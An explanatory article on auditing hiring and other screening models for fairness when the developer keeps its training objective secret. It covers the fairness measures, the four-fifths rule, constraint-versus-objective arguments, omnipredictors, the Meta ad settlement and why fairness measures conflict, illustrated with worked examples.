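# External fairness audits of models whose training objective stays secret

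## The parties, the model and the test

In an external fairness audit, someone outside the organisation that built a decision-making system checks whether the system treats different groups of people as a written rule requires. Employers, lenders, colleges and courts use software to select people from a pool, and discrimination law limits how they may do it. Much of that software now consists of statistical models fitted to records of past cases. A firm may let outsiders test such a model while keeping secret what it built the model to achieve.

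An audit of this kind involves three parties. The developer is the firm or agency that trains the model and chooses its training objective. The standard-setter, which can be a legislature, a regulator or a standards organisation, writes the fairness requirement. The auditor tests whether the model meets that requirement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (Cen and Alur, 2024) distinguishes between internal auditors, who belong to the organisation under audit; external auditors, whom the organisation hires; and third-party auditors, such as regulators, journalists and non-profits, whom it does not hire. Here, "auditor" means an external or third-party auditor.

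### The trainer and the screener

Suppose a firm sells a tool for screening applicants to sales jobs. An employer uploads the applications, the tool gives each one a score between 0 and 1, and the employer interviews everyone who scores above a cut-off. The firm is the developer, and the employer is its customer.

The tool depends on two pieces of software. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2019) call them the trainer and the screener, and note that people often overlook the difference. The trainer searches data on past employees for the scoring rule that does best by some measure, and the screener is the resulting rule. The developer runs the trainer on its own premises before the tool goes on sale, and perhaps again when updating it. The screener runs every time someone applies for a job. In the arrangement discussed here, the auditor has access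 only to the screener.

The measure by which the trainer ranks scoring rules is the training objective, or loss function. Let x₁ to xₙ be the applications of n past employees, y₁ to yₙ a recorded outcome for each of them, and f a candidate scoring rule. The trainer looks for the f with the smallest average loss:

L(f) = [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)] / n

The function ℓ penalizes the distance between the score f(x) and the recorded outcome y, which is the target variable. A common choice is the squared difference, (f(x) − y)². Kleinberg and colleagues use first-year sales in a hypothetical case. The running example borrows this in a simplified form, with y equal to 1 for an employee whose first-year sales reached a quota and 0 for everyone else.

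The developer could have picked a different target, such as two-year sales, a manager's rating, or whether the employee stayed. It could also have kept the target and changed ℓ, so that overlooking a good salesperson was penalized five times as heavily as interviewing a poor one. Each choice can yield a different screener from the same records, and Kleinberg and colleagues describe algorithms as extremely sensitive to the choice of outcome. Both choices are part of the training objective as defined here, and the developer discloses neither, so the auditor of the hiring tool does not know that the target is a sales quota. Whether anyone should accept that secrecy depends on how well a test of the outputs can substitute for disclosure.

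A fairness constraint is a condition on the model's outputs, across people or groups, that must hold whatever the objective is. One example is "No group's selection rate may fall below four-fifths of the highest group's rate." A fairness constraint does not refer to ℓ or the training data, and this one does not refer to y either. The developer can still make L(f) as small as possible among the scoring rules that satisfy the condition, using whatever technique it chooses. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) sorts the known methods into those that modify the model and those that modify the data it learns from.

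The auditor tests the constraint on held-out data, meaning cases not used in training, because a model can fit chance patterns in its training data and so behave differently on new people. The audit set consists of the held-out cases that the auditor runs through the model.

### What the auditor can see

An auditor may have anything from a spreadsheet of old decisions to the run of the developer's servers. In rising order, the main kinds of access are these:

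- Output records only. The auditor receives a list of past applicants and the decision on each, and cannot submit cases of its own.
- Black-box access. The auditor submits inputs of its choice and sees the outputs, without seeing code, weights, training data or objective. Cen and Alur liken this to the position of anyone who types a query into Google Search.
- Gray-box access. The auditor also sees some internal quantities. Cen and Alur give the example of log probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities that a model assigns to its possible outputs.
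- White-box access. The auditor can inspect the screener's code and its weights, which are the numbers that training has fixed.
- Access to the whole pipeline. The auditor also gets the training data and the trainer, and with the trainer the objective.

Kleinberg and colleagues want nearly full pipeline access. They would require developers to store every component of an algorithm, including the training data, and make it all available for examination and experiment. The arrangement discussed here allows only black-box access.

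Even that allows some experiments that are impossible with a human recruiter. An auditor can submit an application, change one line, submit it again and compare the scores. Kleinberg and colleagues also point out that reading an algorithm's code does not generally reveal what the algorithm will do, and that one has to run it to find out.

With black-box access, an auditor may see only the decision, such as "interview" or "reject", or the score behind it. Some fairness measures can be calculated from the decision alone, but others require the score.

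### Four measures of fairness

The auditor of the hiring tool assembles an audit set of 1,000 applicants, 500 from group A and 500 from group B. These are protected groups, such as men and women or two ethnic groups, defined by a characteristic on which the law restricts differential treatment. The auditor must know each applicant's group, but the screener need not receive this information. The screener selects 150 applicants from group A and 120 from group B.

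A group's selection rate is the number selected divided by the number who applied. For group A it is 150/500, or 30%, and for group B it is 120/500, or 24%.

The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the most selected group:

impact ratio = Pr(selected | group B) / Pr(selected | group A) = 0.24 / 0.30 = 0.80

The vertical bar means "given", so Pr(selected | group B) is the share of group B that the screener selects. With more than two groups, each group's selection rate is compared, as a ratio, with the highest group's rate.

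The demographic parity gap subtracts where the impact ratio divides:

demographic parity gap = Pr(selected | group A) − Pr(selected | group B) = 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06

Both measures use the same two selection rates, but one can change while the other stays the same. If the screener had selected 3% of group A and 2.4% of group B, the ratio would still be 0.80, but the gap would fall to 0.006. If it had selected 90% and 84%, the gap would still be 0.06, but the ratio would rise to 0.93.

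Neither figure depends on whether the screener chose well. The two remaining measures do, so they require an outcome for each applicant. Suppose, for illustration, that the auditor somehow knew which of the 1,000 would reach the sales quota if hired:

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Would reach quota | Selected and would reach quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 150 | 200 | 120 |
| B | 500 | 120 | 160 | 96 |

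Equal error rates means that the screener makes each type of mistake equally often in both groups. One mistake is to reject an applicant who would have reached the quota (a false negative), and the other is to select an applicant who would not (a false positive). With Y = 1 for people who would reach the quota and Y = 0 for the rest, the condition is:

Pr(rejected | Y = 1, group A) = Pr(rejected | Y = 1, group B)

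Pr(selected | Y = 0, group A) = Pr(selected | Y = 0, group B)

The screener rejects 80 of the 200 people in group A who would reach the quota and 64 of the 160 in group B, which is 40% in each group. It selects 30 of the 300 people in group A who would fall short (10%) and 24 of the 340 in group B (about 7%). It therefore satisfies the first equation and misses the second by about three percentage points. A constraint can require both equations or only one, and in practice it would allow some tolerance.

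Calibration concerns the scores. A calibrated screener's scores can be read as probabilities, and they mean the same thing in every group:

Pr(Y = 1 | score = p, group g) = p, for every score p and every group g

If the score is calibrated for both groups, 70% of the applicants in each group with a score of 0.7 would reach the quota. If only 55% of the group B applicants with that score would reach it, their scores are too high. Few applicants share the same score, so auditors usually sort the scores into bands and compare each band's average score with the share of its members who have the outcome. An auditor who sees only the decisions "interview" or "reject", not the scores, cannot carry out this test.

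The last two columns of the table are harder to obtain than the others. An employer never observes the first-year sales of an applicant it turned away, so real outcome data tend to cover only the people who got the job. The auditor also needs an outcome to use as Y, and when the developer keeps its target variable secret, that outcome has to come from elsewhere, such as the text of the constraint. The auditor can calculate the impact ratio and the demographic parity gap from decisions and group membership alone.

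### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for any of these measures comes from American employment law. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures with the Labor Department, the Justice Department and the Civil Service Commission. Under the Guidelines, an impact ratio below four-fifths (0.80) is generally a sign of "adverse impact", a substantially different rate of selection that disadvantages a race, sex or ethnic group.

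The agencies worked through the arithmetic in a set of questions and answers, the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines Interpretation and Clarification*. In one example, an employer hires 60% of white applicants, 51% of Black applicants, 48% of Hispanic applicants and 45% of American Indian applicants. Dividing the last three rates by 60% gives ratios of 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Under the rule, only the 0.75 ratio for American Indian applicants indicates adverse impact.

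The Hispanic ratio in that example is exactly 0.80, as is group B's ratio in the audit of the hiring tool, and the agencies treat exactly 0.80 as passing. Published versions of the rule differ on this point. Feldman and colleagues first define disparate impact as a ratio of 0.8 or less, which would include the hiring tool, but later in the same paper they require a ratio below 0.8, which would exclude it. Even if the tool passes, it has no margin. Had the screener selected 119 people from group B instead of 120, the ratio would have been 0.793, and a different sample of 1,000 applicants could easily change the count by more than one.

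The four-fifths rule is a rule of thumb, not the legal test of discrimination. The agencies described it as "a practical means of keeping the attention of the enforcement agencies" on serious discrepancies, and they gave examples in which it misleads in each direction. In one, rejecting everyone with an arrest record would disqualify 10% of Hispanic applicants and 4% of non-Hispanic white applicants nationwide. The selection rates are then 90% and 96%, and their ratio is about 0.94, well above 0.8. The agencies would still find adverse impact, because the sample is very large and Hispanic applicants are two and a half times as likely to be disqualified. In the other, an employer picks three of 20 men and one of 10 women. The ratio is 0.67, below 0.8, but the agencies would draw no conclusion from only four hires.

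A ratio below 0.80 does not settle a lawsuit, because Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the federal statute on job discrimination, lets an employer defend a practice that has a disparate impact by showing that it is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. The EEOC and its partner agencies also wrote that unlawful discrimination may be present whatever the difference in selection rates, so an employer with a ratio above 0.80 is not immune.

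The Guidelines also apply the ratio first to an employer's whole selection process for a job, which might include an application form, a written test, a background check and an interview. A screening tool is one step in that process, and its ratio can differ from the ratio among the people finally hired. If the whole process shows no adverse impact, the Guidelines usually do not require the employer to examine each step individually.

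The Guidelines' standing is now in doubt. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, published *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026). It concluded that the Guidelines, which were still in effect, are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects without regard to an employer's likely intent. Its detailed criticism concerned the studies that employers must produce to justify a selection procedure, and it did not discuss the four-fifths rule by name. The opinion does not amend Title VII or end private or state-law claims, as the National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) noted. The federal personnel office removed references to the Guidelines from its own regulations effective July 31, according to NT Lakis, a law firm.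 The National Law Review reported, before any final rule had appeared, that the EEOC's regulatory agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 to rescind the agency's interpretive portions of the Guidelines, effective January 2027. It added that, according to the EEOC, the change would not affect how other agencies interpret and apply the Guidelines.

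## The argument for separating the constraint from the objective

The auditor of the hiring tool found an impact ratio of 0.80 without learning that the tool predicts a sales quota. The legal standing of the four-fifths rule may change, but an auditor could also apply any other threshold on selection rates without knowing the model's objective. The case for auditing models with secret objectives generalizes from this observation.

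### The problem in symbols

A developer under a fairness constraint has to solve this problem:

choose f to minimize L(f), subject to g(f, P) ≤ ε

Here f is the model, including the cut-off that turns its scores into decisions, and L is the training objective. P is the mix of applicants on whom employers will use the model, including their groups and, where the constraint depends on them, their outcomes. The function g measures unfairness, and ε (epsilon) is the most unfairness the standard-setter will tolerate. For the demographic parity gap, g is the gap, and ε might be 0.05. For the four-fifths rule, g is 1 minus the impact ratio, and ε is 0.20.

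The feasible set consists of all models f for which g(f, P) ≤ ε. The standard-setter sets its boundary, and the developer picks the model in the set with the smallest L. The auditor only has to establish whether a given model is in the set.

Cen and Alur define the auditor's task in almost the same way. An algorithm f complies with a requirement g if g(f) ≤ 0, which is the same condition with ε moved to the other side. They fit several requirements into this form, including similar selection rates across groups, a cap on the worst harm a system may do, and similar treatment of similar people. The definition does not include the developer's objective.

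### Five premises

The argument for leaving L secret has five premises:

1. The standard-setter can write the fairness requirement as a condition on the model's outputs.
2. Whether that condition holds depends only on the model and the population.
3. A held-out sample can show whether it holds.
4. The model that the auditor tests is the model that people face.
5. Meeting the condition is what fairness, or the law, requires.

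If all five are true, an auditor can certify a model as fair, or as lawful, without knowing what the developer trained it to do. If any is false, the auditor may still learn something useful, but the certificate means less than it appears to.

Premises 1 and 5 are in tension because a condition that an auditor can compute from outputs is likely to leave out something that judges or the public care about, such as the reason for a decision. Premises 3 and 4 are practical matters of sample size and control over the software. Premise 2 is a point of logic, and it is the reason the auditor doesn't need to know the objective.

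### Why the objective drops out

Let f(x) be 1 if the model selects applicant x and 0 if it does not. Group A's selection rate is then

Pr(selected | group A) = Σ P(x | group A) · f(x)

where the sum runs over all possible applications x, each weighted by how common it is in the group. The formula contains applicants and decisions and nothing else. If two developers with different objectives arrive at the same f, their selection rates are identical, and so is every quantity that an auditor calculates from those rates.

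Knowing the training objective would not be enough to determine whether a model is fair. Cen and Alur point out that one training procedure can yield many different models, depending on the data, the initial weights and other details. Those models may differ in fairness even though they share an objective.

The objective affects the impact ratio only through f. A developer that predicts first-year sales may well end up with a different ratio from one that predicts two-year sales, but an auditor who can observe what f does learns nothing more about the ratio from knowing L. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car. The damage to the dummy is the same whether the manufacturer designed the car for speed or for low fuel consumption.

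The premise requires careful definitions of the model f and the population P. An employer that raises the cut-off has changed f, so the old test no longer applies. If applicants rewrite their applications in response to the tool, P changes too, but the test still does not depend on the training objective L.

When a constraint depends on an outcome, the standard-setter has to name that outcome. If a standard requires equal error rates but lets each developer define an error, then g contains the target variable, which is part of the training objective, and premise 2 fails. Among applicants who would reach quota, the hiring tool rejects 40% in each group. Among those who would stay for two years, the same decisions might reject 30% in one group and 50% in the other.

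Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) named a large family of conditions that meet these requirements. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, they call a criterion "oblivious" if it depends only on the joint distribution of the outcome, the protected group and the prediction. With two groups, two outcomes and two decisions, that distribution has eight entries. The earlier table for the hiring tool gives all eight, which are enough to calculate the tool's selection and error rates.

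Hardt and colleagues add that an oblivious analysis is often the only one possible, because a score's formula and training data are not public. They also proved that such tests cannot distinguish between some situations that people would judge very differently, which is a problem for premise 5 but not for premise 2.

### A limit instead of a goal

Many methods for training fair models add a penalty to the loss instead of setting a limit. The developer minimizes L(f) + λ · g(f, P), where λ (lambda) is the rate at which the developer trades unfairness against its other aims.

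An outside body could not sensibly choose λ without knowing L. A λ of 10 would be severe if L ranged from 0 to 1, but trivial if L counted dollars of lost revenue. The limit ε has the same units as g, so the standard-setter can choose it without knowing the developer's business. A constraint is therefore much more workable than a penalty if the objective is to stay secret.

Legal rules usually limit an activity without setting its goals, according to Thomas Nachbar, a law professor at the University of Virginia. In *Algorithmic Fairness, Algorithmic Discrimination* (2021), he calls such rules "side constraints", a term from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A side constraint takes no account of the activity's goals, overrides them in any conflict, and requires nothing more once it is met. Nachbar's example is agriculture. Farms exist to produce food, and the law restricts how they may do so,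 but nobody farms in order to be fair. If fairness were something to maximize, every step in farming would have to serve it, and no amount of fairness would be enough.

Nachbar also argues that the law can hold decision-makers to account without transparency, since human decisions are hardly transparent either. He agrees with the form of the constraint but would dispute premise 5 because, by his account, nearly every American discrimination statute and the Constitution require an inquiry into purpose. A difference in outcomes only starts that inquiry.

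### A public metric and a private loss

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) presented an early version of this division of labour in *Fairness Through Awareness*. They call the party that wants to classify people the vendor, and aim to give it as much freedom as possible "without knowledge of or trust in this party".

Their fairness requirement is that a classifier should treat similar people similarly. They measure similarity with a metric, a function d(x, y) that is near 0 for two people who are alike for the task at hand and larger for people who differ. They expect that a regulator would typically impose the metric or a civil rights organisation would propose it, and they want it to be public and open to continual refinement.

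The classifier M assigns each person a probability for each outcome, such as a 70% chance of an interview. The requirement, known as a Lipschitz condition, is:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y) for every pair of people x and y

D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. For a yes-or-no decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between the two applicants' chances of a yes. If d(x, y) is 0.1 and the first applicant has a 70% chance of an interview, the second must have a chance between 60% and 80%.

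Subject to that condition, the classifier minimizes the vendor's expected loss, whatever the loss function is. Dwork and colleagues show that this is a linear program, a type of optimization problem that computers solve efficiently. A solution always exists, because giving everyone the same chance of each outcome satisfies the condition under any metric. Vendors with very different goals can also use the same metric. With a metric for creditworthiness, one advertiser could aim a product at people with poor credit and another at people with good credit.

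Dwork and colleagues gave the classification to a trusted data owner rather than relying on an auditor. In their example, an advertising network sorted visitors to a website into 66 market segments, and the bank Capital One used the segment to decide which credit card to show. If the sorting meets the Lipschitz condition, so does the final choice of card, whatever rule the bank applies to the segments, because further processing cannot push two people's probabilities further apart. The bank could therefore keep its rule secret, provided it learned nothing else about the visitor.

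The metric is the weak point, and Dwork and colleagues consider justifying its availability one of the most challenging aspects of their framework. The condition is also hard to test because it covers every pair of people, and an audit set of 1,000 applicants contains 499,500 pairs. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) praises the framework's modularity but notes that no method working from a sample can guarantee the condition for the whole population. Most later work on audits uses group measures such as selection rates, which involve only a few averages.

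### Certifying the data

Feldman and colleagues imagine an employer, Alice, who selects people with a proprietary algorithm, and an auditor, Bob, who must judge whether it could have a disparate impact. Bob never runs the algorithm and sees only the data it works from.

The method treats any selection rule as a guess about group membership. For the hiring tool, the guess is "group A" for everyone it selects and "group B" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong for the 24% of group B whom the tool selects and the 70% of group A whom it rejects. The balanced error rate is the unweighted average of these two figures, (0.24 + 0.70)/2 = 0.47. A coin toss would give 0.50, so the tool's decisions predict an applicant's group slightly better than chance.

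The same reasoning works for any rule. Let β (beta) be the share of group B that the rule selects. If the impact ratio is 0.8 or less, the rule selects at least β/0.8 = 1.25β of group A and rejects at most 1 − 1.25β of it. The guess therefore has

balanced error rate ≤ [β + (1 − 1.25β)] / 2 = 1/2 − β/8

A rule that selects a fraction β of group B can have a disparate impact only if the other attributes can predict the protected attribute with a balanced error of at most 1/2 − β/8. For β = 0.24, the threshold is 0.47. If Bob can show that every predictor has a balanced error above 0.47, he has ruled out disparate impact for every rule that selects 24% of group B.

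Feldman and colleagues' certificate covers any objective, because whatever the developer optimizes, the result is a rule that takes the attributes other than the protected one and returns a decision. They say the certificate holds even when a classifier is trained to predict a different outcome from the one recorded in the data. They trained three types of classifier on certified data sets and found no disparate impact.

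The certificate is hard to earn because a data set fails if some possible rule would have a disparate impact, even if the developer's own rule has none. Many data sets are likely to fail, since, as Hardt and colleagues note, other attributes often encode the protected one. The test also gets stricter as the rule selects a smaller share of group B. At 2%, the threshold is 0.4975, and a predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough to deny the certificate. Bob also has to assume that no better predictor than his is possible, because a better one might succeed where his failed.

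Feldman and colleagues also assume that Alice is not secretly using the protected attribute while denying it, because their certificate concerns rules that work from the other attributes. They concede that a lying Alice might be more plausible, but say that her lie would be much harder to detect. An auditor who tests outputs does not need this assumption, because any effect of the hidden attribute on selection rates will appear in the decisions.

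### Testing the outputs

In *Ethical algorithm design should guide technology regulation* (Brookings, 2020), the computer scientists Michael Kearns and Aaron Roth proposed giving regulators access to the model itself. They wrote that checking whether an algorithm has similar false positive rates in two populations takes black-box experiments and a small number of averages, and does not require its code.

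Kearns and Roth's main example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported a stark difference between its false positive rates for Black and white defendants. Kearns and Roth also mention allegations that Apple's credit card gave women lower limits. They suggest that a regulator with black-box access to the model could have investigated this through a controlled, confidential experiment. Comparing COMPAS's false positive rates also requires a record of who later reoffended.

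### How a developer can comply

A developer has to find a model that meets the constraint and still serves the developer's own purpose. Researchers have worked out ways to do this before, during and after training.

Feldman and colleagues alter the data before training. For each attribute, they shift the values in every group to a common distribution while keeping the order within each group. In an invented example with admission-test scores, a man with 500 and a woman with 750 rank equally high among their own sex, so both receive 625. The repaired scores no longer reveal anyone's sex, and the developer can use them for any objective. But this method, too, depends on the developer's good faith, because the developer must actually use the repaired scores in place of the originals.

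The method of Hardt and colleagues adjusts the finished model without changing its training. The adjusted rule selects each applicant with a probability that depends on the model's decision and the applicant's group. With two decisions and two groups, the developer has four probabilities to set. The expected loss and the error rates are both linear in these probabilities, so a linear program finds the best setting.

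In the hiring example, the tool's false negative rates already match, but its false positive rates are 10% in group A and about 7% in group B. The developer can make both error rates match by leaving group A as it is and changing who gets interviewed in group B. The employer then interviews a random 44 of every 45 people the tool selected in group B, and a random one in 30 of those it rejected. On average, group B gets 130 interviews instead of 120. As before, 96 of them go to people who would reach the quota, but the number that go to people who would not rises from 24 to 34, so the employer pays for ten more wasted interviews.

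This adjustment is the best one if the developer's loss weights a wasted interview and a missed salesperson equally. If it weights a missed salesperson five times as heavily, the solution to the linear program is to interview all 1,000 applicants. Each rule has equal error rates across groups, and the auditor can confirm this without knowing the developer's loss.

To set the probabilities, the developer needs a sample that records each person's outcome, group and decision. It then needs to know every new applicant's group and treats applicants differently because of their group, which discrimination law may not allow. Nachbar reports considerable debate over whether an intention to help a disadvantaged group can justify explicitly classifying people by group.

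*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors* (2017), another paper Srebro co-wrote, found that adjusting a finished model can also give a poor result for some common loss functions, even if the developer starts from the best possible unconstrained model. It concluded that the constraint has to be built into training. Only someone who knows L can do that, so the developer has to do it, and the auditor's test stays the same.

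### Training before anyone has chosen the loss

Work on "omnipredictors" extends the separation so that even the party training the model need not know the loss function. *Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) starts from the case of perfect knowledge, in which someone who knows each applicant's true probability of reaching the quota can minimize any loss without looking at the data again. If the two kinds of mistake are equally bad, the employer should interview everyone whose probability is above 1/2. If missing a salesperson who would reach the quota is five times as bad as a wasted interview, it should interview everyone above 1/6.

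Nobody can learn the true probabilities in general, and an omnipredictor is a substitute for them. It is defined for a family of loss functions and a class of comparison rules. For each loss in the family, a simple conversion turns the omnipredictor's scores into decisions that do almost as well as the best comparison rule for that loss.

Gopalan and colleagues found such predictors through research on fairness. A multicalibrated predictor's scores are calibrated both overall and within each of a large collection of subgroups. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions on how sharply the loss can change, a multicalibrated predictor is also an omnipredictor for convex loss functions, a broad family that includes the squared difference. The proof assumes a learning method that can find a rule slightly better than chance whenever the class contains a good one. Multicalibration does not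 guarantee the result for non-convex losses or for some larger classes of comparison rules.

*Omnipredictors for Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Livni-Navon and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to fairness constraints. A constraint makes it harder to turn scores into decisions, because whether one applicant can have an interview depends on who else gets one. The paper's method treats the scores as true probabilities, simulates the population from them and solves the constrained problem in the simulation. One predictor can then serve many losses and many constraints, including budget limits, equal selection rates and equal error rates. Nobody has to choose among these before training, but the trainer must know which groups the constraints will refer to, and the predictor must meet accuracy and calibration conditions within each group.

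Hu and colleagues also describe a loss function that would defeat the purpose of a group constraint. A lender that counted every repaid loan to the protected group as a cost would meet its quota by lending to the members most likely to default.

Even with an omnipredictor, the trainer must know the target variable. An omnipredictor trained to predict who will reach a sales quota does not predict who will stay for two years. *Omnipredictors for Regression and the Approximate Rank of Convex Functions* (2024) extends the theory to numerical outcomes, such as sales in dollars, but the trainer must still know which number to predict. Omnipredictors therefore separate fairness from the loss, which is one half of the training objective, but not from the target variable, which is the other.

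Another limit is that omniprediction through multicalibration requires a great deal of data, according to *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025). Recent work has also made the theory more flexible. *Dynamic Regret Bounds for Online Omniprediction with Long Term Constraints* (2025) covers predictions made one after another for many decision-makers, and limits both their excess losses and their total violation of constraints. *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) proves that any predictor lying between an omnipredictor and the true probabilities is also an omnipredictor.

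When a method enforces a constraint on predictions, the constraint may not hold for actual outcomes. *Fairness under Prediction Error in Predict-then-Optimize Pipelines* (2026) measured this in a simulation where a program divided a limited budget so that two groups had equal predicted benefit per head. The true benefits were unequal, and the gap grew with the size of the prediction error, σ, roughly as c · (1 − e^(−σ/τ)), where c is the ceiling it approached and τ is the error at which it reached 63% of c. The simulation tested only this type of constraint, but the result is a reason for auditors to insist on recorded outcomes, rather than the developer's predictions, wherever a constraint refers to outcomes.

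### Reasons for a secret objective and a public standard

The usual reason for secrecy is commercial. Cen and Alur describe the training procedure, which includes the objective, as arguably the most valuable intellectual property in a commercial AI product. Some laws protect this secrecy. California's Consumer Privacy Act requires risk assessments from certain businesses but explicitly does not oblige them to divulge trade secrets.

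A second worry is that an applicant who knew the hiring tool predicts first-year sales could game it by filling the application with whatever suggests a fast start. Kearns and Roth accept that open access to large platforms' systems would invite manipulation by users and copying by competitors. They propose giving access only to regulators, and only for regulatory purposes. They cite finance, where agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission see trading data detailed enough to reveal the strategies of secretive hedge funds.

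That precedent also supports disclosing the objective to a regulator, which a developer might not want. If a regulator can keep a hedge fund's strategy confidential, it can presumably keep a loss function confidential too. Protecting trade secrets and preventing gaming are good reasons not to publish the objective, but weaker reasons to withhold it from a regulator with a duty of confidence.

Convenience is a better argument for not showing the auditor the objective. A test that uses only inputs and outputs does not depend on how the model works. Cen and Alur note that an auditor can apply one standard procedure to many vendors' systems and repeat it after a vendor changes its architecture, as long as the inputs and outputs keep the same form. If each audit began with the objective, every vendor would need a separate investigation by someone who could judge whether that objective was acceptable.

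The case for an outside standard-setter rests on authority. Kearns and Roth point out that several reasonable measures of fairness conflict mathematically, so somebody has to choose among them. Nachbar calls fairness an essentially contested concept, and says that law exists to settle such disagreements for practical purposes. A legislature or regulator can make that choice in public and answer for it, whereas a software vendor has an incentive to satisfy its customers. But choosing the target variable is also partly a question of values, such as whether a good employee is one who sells quickly or one who stays, and this division of labour leaves that choice to the developer. Economists have argued that it should be disclosed too.

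### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur compared access to the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture and the finished model. They concluded that only the finished model shows how the system behaves, because the other materials are compatible with many different models. They therefore want every auditor to have at least black-box access. Such access exposes little of the developer's technology, costs relatively little, and lets an auditor test the system before it goes into use, including in situations that have not yet arisen.

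Cen and Alur also consider software better suited to such tests than human recruiters, who could hide their preferences from an auditor. A model will answer as many queries as the auditor sends. They even say that the results are guaranteed to be faithful to the system's behaviour in practice. That claim is premise 4, and it needs its own support. Later in the same paper, they list several open problems, including how to ensure that the evidence from an audit reflects the deployed system.

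Cen and Alur see no clear need for more than black-box access when a rule concerns only unequal effects, as New York City's law on hiring tools does, provided that the auditor knows the population. They concede that a black-box test cannot reveal what the developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. They also concede that a group-level result does not necessarily show whether the model made a mistake about a particular person, so it may be little help to a rejected applicant who wants redress, and it may not show the developer what to fix. They recommend further access where these questions matter, though they think access to the entire training pipeline is often unnecessary.

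Cen and Alur use Facebook as an example of what an objective can reveal. Around 2017, one of the objectives behind its News Feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. In 2019, the company's data scientists found that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The public heard of the problem from a whistleblower in 2021. Cen and Alur suggest that an auditor who had seen the weights might have prompted the company to justify or abandon them much earlier. An auditor with only black-box access would have needed a reason to test for misinformation.

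## What an outside body must decide when it writes the constraint

An auditor with black-box access needs a rule to test the model against. Premise 1 is that a standard-setter can write this rule as a condition on the model's outputs. The standard-setter must choose a measure, the groups to compare, the population in which to compare them, and a tolerance. If the measure counts errors, it must also specify the outcome that makes a decision an error.

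| Choice | Options for the hiring tool | What the standard-setter needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Measure | Impact ratio; equal false negative rates | Whom each kind of mistake harms |
| Groups | Men and women; every combination of sex and race | Which characteristics the law protects |
| Reference population | All applicants; only those with a required licence | Who applies for the jobs |
| Outcome | Reaching a sales quota; staying for two years | Which outcomes employers record |
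| Tolerance | A ratio of at least 0.80; at least 0.90 | What the limit costs |

The standard-setter can choose a measure, groups, a population and an outcome without knowing the training objective, though it may have to ask employers or the developer for data on applicants and outcomes. The tolerance is harder to choose because the burden it places on the developer depends on the objective.

### The constraint on Meta's housing ads

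The June 2022 settlement between Meta and the US government shows how much the wording of a constraint matters. The Justice Department had alleged that Meta's ad delivery algorithms skewed the audience for housing ads by sex and estimated race or ethnicity. Under the settlement, Meta built a Variance Reduction System to correct this.

The measure compares the eligible audience, everyone the advertiser's targeting allows to see an ad, with the actual audience, everyone who sees it. Because the eligible audience is the reference population, the measure cannot detect a skew in the targeting itself. The settlement dealt with targeting separately. According to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc* case page, Meta may not offer housing advertisers any targeting options that relate to characteristics protected under the Fair Housing Act.

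Group membership was partly estimated using BISG, a method that infers race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address. Guidehouse, the firm that checked Meta's compliance, examined how much the results might change with BISG's probability thresholds.

*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) criticizes several of the settlement's terms. The settlement counts impressions (appearances of an ad) instead of the people who see it. If 500 men each see an ad once and 100 women each see it five times, the impressions are equal, but the ad has reached five times as many men as women. The terms also let Meta reduce disparities by cutting access overall, and apply the system only to small advertisers. A standard-setter could have avoided all these weaknesses without knowing what Meta's delivery system optimizes.

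### Why no model can satisfy every measure

The choice of measure matters because the common measures conflict. Chouldechova (2017) showed this in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, using an identity that links four quantities. The base rate p is the share of a group that has the outcome, such as reaching the sales quota. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of selected people who have the outcome. The other two are the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR).

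Within a group, the fraction of people who are selected and have the outcome is p × (1 − FNR). The fraction who are selected and lack it is (1 − p) × FPR. By the definition of PPV, the second fraction is (1 − PPV)/PPV times the first, so

(1 − p) × FPR = p × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV

and dividing by 1 − p gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ unless the PPV is 1, which means that the screener never selects anyone who would fall short.

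Suppose another screener receives 400 applicants from each group. The base rate is 0.5 in group A and 0.25 in group B, and both groups have a PPV of 0.75 and an FNR of 0.25.

| Group | Would reach quota | Selected | Selected and would reach quota | Selected and would fall short | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 200 | 150 | 50 | 50/200 = 0.25 |
| B | 100 | 100 | 75 | 25 | 25/300 = 0.083 |

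In both groups, three out of four interviewees would succeed, and the screener finds three-quarters of the good salespeople. But an applicant who would not succeed is three times as likely to get an interview in group A as in the other group, and the impact ratio is 0.5, far below the four-fifths threshold.

Any fix causes another problem. To raise group B's false positive rate to 0.25, the employer must interview 50 more people from group B who would fall short of the quota, which lowers the group's PPV to 0.5. To reach four-fifths of group A's selection rate, it must interview 160 people from group B in total. Only 100 people in the group would reach the quota, so the PPV can be at most 0.625. The employer could instead interview fewer people from group A, but that would deny interviews to some good applicants.

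The same identity explains why the original hiring tool had equal false negative rates but unequal false positive rates. Its PPV was 80% in both groups, but the base rates were 40% and 32%.

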